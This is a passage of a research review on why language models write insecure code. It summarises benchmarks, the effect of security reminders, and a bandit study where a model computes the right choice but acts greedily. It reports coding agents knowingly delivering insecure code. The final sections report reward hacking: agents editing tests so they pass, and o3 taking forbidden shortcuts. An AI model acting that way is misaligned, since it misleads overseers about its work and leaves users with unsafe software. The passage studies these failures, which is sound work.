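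Without a reminder, OpenAI's o1 wrote a correct program 62 percent of the time, more often than any other model, but a correct and secure one only 31 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest rate of correct and secure programs, 37 percent. On average, the exploits worked on about half of each model's correct programs.

### A general reminder and an exact one

Vero and colleagues then tried two reminders. One was an instruction to follow security best practices. The other gave specific instructions for avoiding every weakness they associated with the application. A real developer could rarely list all those weaknesses in advance. They give exact scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 351 of the tasks, from which the last two columns below are calculated.

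| Reminder | Correct and secure | Correct but exploitable | Not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 20.7% | 46.4% |
| General | 34.5% | 11.0% | 54.5% |
| Exact weaknesses | 35.4% | 5.6% | 59.0% |

The exact reminder cut the number of exploitable programs by almost three-quarters. But the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while the share that didn't work rose by 12.6. Among working programs, the secure share rose from 61 to 86 percent, so looking only at those programs would miss the increase in broken ones.

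The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) improved considerably with just the general reminder, and the reminders broke far fewer of their programs. For some applications, such as the forum, a reminder turned mostly insecure programs into mostly secure ones, so the models evidently could write the secure version.

### How a safer program stops working

A safe solution is often longer and easier to get wrong. A calculator that can't use `eval` has to check the input and compute the result some other way. Secure calculators were about 15 percent longer than exploitable ones, while the difference across all the applications was 5 percent.

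The defence can also change what the program does. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a task that required the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists files. After criticizing its own code, Qwen2.5 14B changed the program to list the files another way. This stopped attackers from inserting their own commands, but the program failed the functional test. In another task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a more secure type of encryption that the rest of the system could not decrypt. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a program so strict about its input that it rejected valid lists of a user's preferred languages. These cases differ from the over-application in everyday advice because the danger was real and only the remedy was excessive.

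Patir and colleagues measured the trade-off on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks with both kinds of test. These are the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, with one attempt per task:

| Condition | Correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 84.9% | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 87.8% |
| Criticizes and rewrites its code | 59.7% | 57.1% | 95.8% |
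| Works as an agent with files and a command line | 96.6% | 91.6% | 94.8% |

With the reminder, 20 programs that had failed the security test passed it, and 6 that had passed it failed. The reminder's effect on whether programs worked was small enough to be chance. On BaxBench, it raised the model's combined score from 34.2 to 38.3 percent, also without a loss of function. So a reminder does not always cause the heavy losses seen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Self-criticism did much more damage. The best results on both benchmarks came from letting the model work as an agent, which allowed it to test its code.

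### Naming the weakness

Newer models write safer code without help, though how much safer depends on the test. *SPLASH* (October 2026) found security flaws in 6 percent of Claude Opus 5's working programs and 8 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's on 80 tasks. On a larger set, the figures for 11 open models ranged from 24 to 60 percent. About a third of coding agents' working solutions were insecure, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70 percent of the working code that agents wrote for real-world tasks.

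*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether naming the relevant weakness helps models write secure code. For each task, a separate language model read the request and predicted which entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming flaws, might apply. The researchers then added the official descriptions and defences for those entries to the prompt. The model that chose the entries never saw the right answers or any code. The table averages each model's results over C++, Java and Python.

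| Model | Safe code, no reminder | Safe code, general reminder | Safe code, likely weaknesses described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.9% | 83.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.4% | 71.1% | 90.6% |

The results in the first column look much worse than the *SPLASH* results, but some of these tasks ask for unsafe code. One task is to put "This is a long string" into a buffer that is too small for it, then copy it into an even smaller one with a function that doesn't check the length. A model that follows these instructions will write unsafe code. The reminder may therefore improve results partly by resolving a conflict between the user's instructions and good practice, rather than by helping the model remember anything.

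The scores also don't measure whether the programs work. A small language model trained to recognize unsafe code graded the programs, and nobody ran them. For example, the safe solution to the string task cuts the sentence short and prints only "This is a".

Xu and colleagues tested six open models on CWEval, which runs the generated code. The share of tasks with a correct and secure solution was 49.7 percent without a reminder, 61.9 percent with a general reminder and 69.6 percent with one that described the weaknesses. The share with a correct solution, secure or not, fell only from 81.1 to 78.9 percent. However, a task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so a reminder could have broken many individual programs without lowering that figure much.

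Their best evidence about knowledge comes from controls on the first set of tasks, with four smaller open models:

| Addition to the prompt | Safe code |
|---|---|
| General request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Weaknesses chosen at random | 44.2% |
| Names of the likely weaknesses | 88.0% |
| Names, descriptions and defences | 91.2% |

Naming random weaknesses also makes the prompt longer and more worrying, but it helped far less than naming relevant ones, so general caution can't explain most of the gain. The names alone helped almost as much as the full guidance, which means the models mostly knew the defences already but seem not to have connected the task with the danger. Some names do give away part of the remedy, such as "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", but the model still has to write the check.

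A general reminder can also have almost no effect. In *CIPHER* (2026), a test of cryptographic code, asking for secure code reduced the share of vulnerable answers only from 74.2 to 71.7 percent across seven models.

### Whether models recognize the weaknesses they write

Patir and colleagues tested what models know about security, separately from the code they write, by turning 456 published rules for secure programming into 6,382 questions. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. Four systems, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, averaged between 86 and 97 percent on the different sets of rules. Yet when GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote code for the CWEval benchmark without a reminder about security, more than a quarter of its working programs were insecure.

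This shows a gap between general knowledge and practice, but it doesn't show that the model knew the rule behind each failure. A model can answer most questions about a rule and still not know how it applies to an unusual function. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions also tended to write more correct and secure code, so differences in knowledge may explain some of the failures.

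Blain and Noiseux run Cobalt AI, whose software looks for flaws in programs and, in some cases, proves that a certain input triggers them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), they took 89 programs with proven flaws and had the model that wrote each one review it for security problems. The models identified 70 as vulnerable.

That is a closer match between knowledge and behaviour, but a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. The same models would also have to review safe programs to show that they can tell them from vulnerable ones. Asking a model to look for security problems is also a strong cue.

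In a separate test, telling the models to follow good security practice, and specifically to guard against integer overflow, reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent. Integer overflow happens when a number becomes too large for the space the computer gives it. The instruction hardly affected the memory-allocation programs, where such overflows were a common flaw. However, the proofs assume 32-bit arithmetic, and many of these calculations would not overflow on a modern 64-bit machine.

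Drawing more samples doesn't help much either. For 86 percent of the working but insecure programs in *SPLASH*, all the other samples from the same model for the same task were also insecure. A secure program was rarely the model's second most likely output, whereas the right name sometimes is for a factual question.

Sometimes the model identifies the risk without any prompting. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined 434 runs in which a coding agent had produced a vulnerability. In 90 of them (21 percent), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk while working and delivered the insecure code anyway. A reminder that only pointed out the risk would have added no new information in those runs.

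### Working out the right choice and making another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a much simpler task. The agents chose among coloured buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own average, and had 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible. An agent that sticks with the best button it has found so far may never find a better one.

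A standard rule for this problem is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest. In its usual form, the score is:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent learns more about a button. The bonus is infinite for a button the agent has never pressed, so the agent tries every button at least once.

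The researchers told Gemma 2 27B to write out the rule, calculate the scores and act on them. In 87 percent of cases, its calculation picked out the right button. But after correct calculations it pressed that button only 21 percent of the time. In 58 percent of cases it made the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction puts this figure at 64 percent.)

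The model had just written down what it needed, and the prompt had told it to act on it, so recall can't be the problem. This also counts against the idea that writing out a fact makes it usable, which held up well for birth months and two-step questions. Something made the model favour a button with a known reward even when the text pointed to another. The smallest Gemma model instead tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if the reward was low.

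Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards from the buttons. Both made better choices afterwards. With ten buttons, the share that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share it explored from 50 to 70 percent.

So changing the rewards in training can change the behaviour. But the 87 and 21 percent figures come from the largest model, which they did not train. A model can also explore more without following its own calculations more faithfully. They also tried making the agents press every button once at the start. The largest model then did almost as well as UCB, which suggests that its main difficulty was trying something new.

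### Missing knowledge and competing incentives

A model can write a bad program because it doesn't think of a relevant fact or because it has a reason to act against it. Naming the fact should help in the first case but do little in the second. By this test, the smaller models that wrote safe code once they saw the names of the weaknesses had mostly failed to recall or apply what they knew, while the agents that noted a risk and ignored it had some other problem.

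That other problem can be the difficulty of applying a fact, rather than an incentive. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions that require the same knowledge but make it progressively harder to apply. Supplying the knowledge brought nearly all the models to between 83 and 100 percent on the middle level, but only to between 63 and 94 percent on the hardest. Adding an explanation of how to apply the knowledge raised every model's score on the hardest level by 3 to 15 points. Similarly, a coding agent may notice a risk but not know how to remove it without breaking the program.

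Incentives are a more likely explanation when the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score. For example, an agent told to repair a program might edit the tests so that they pass. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings where they could exploit a task's wording or scoring, and every model did so to some extent. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adapted tests from the evaluation groups METR and Palisade and found that OpenAI's o3 took such shortcuts far more than the other four models, often even when the instructions forbade it.

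The prompt contained the prohibition, so o3 did not need to recall that the user objected. It might still have failed to recognize that a particular shortcut broke the rule, and another language model classified the runs. But a reminder does little if training has repeatedly rewarded the shortcut.

Training may lead to insecure code in a similar way, because rewarding programs for passing functional tests gives a model no incentive to make them secure. Vero and colleagues recommend making security an explicit goal of training. Blain and Noiseux suspect instead that models imitate the unguarded code common on the internet. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, both on security questions and on the code it writes. If its answers stayed the same while its code became less secure, reinforcement learning would be the cause.
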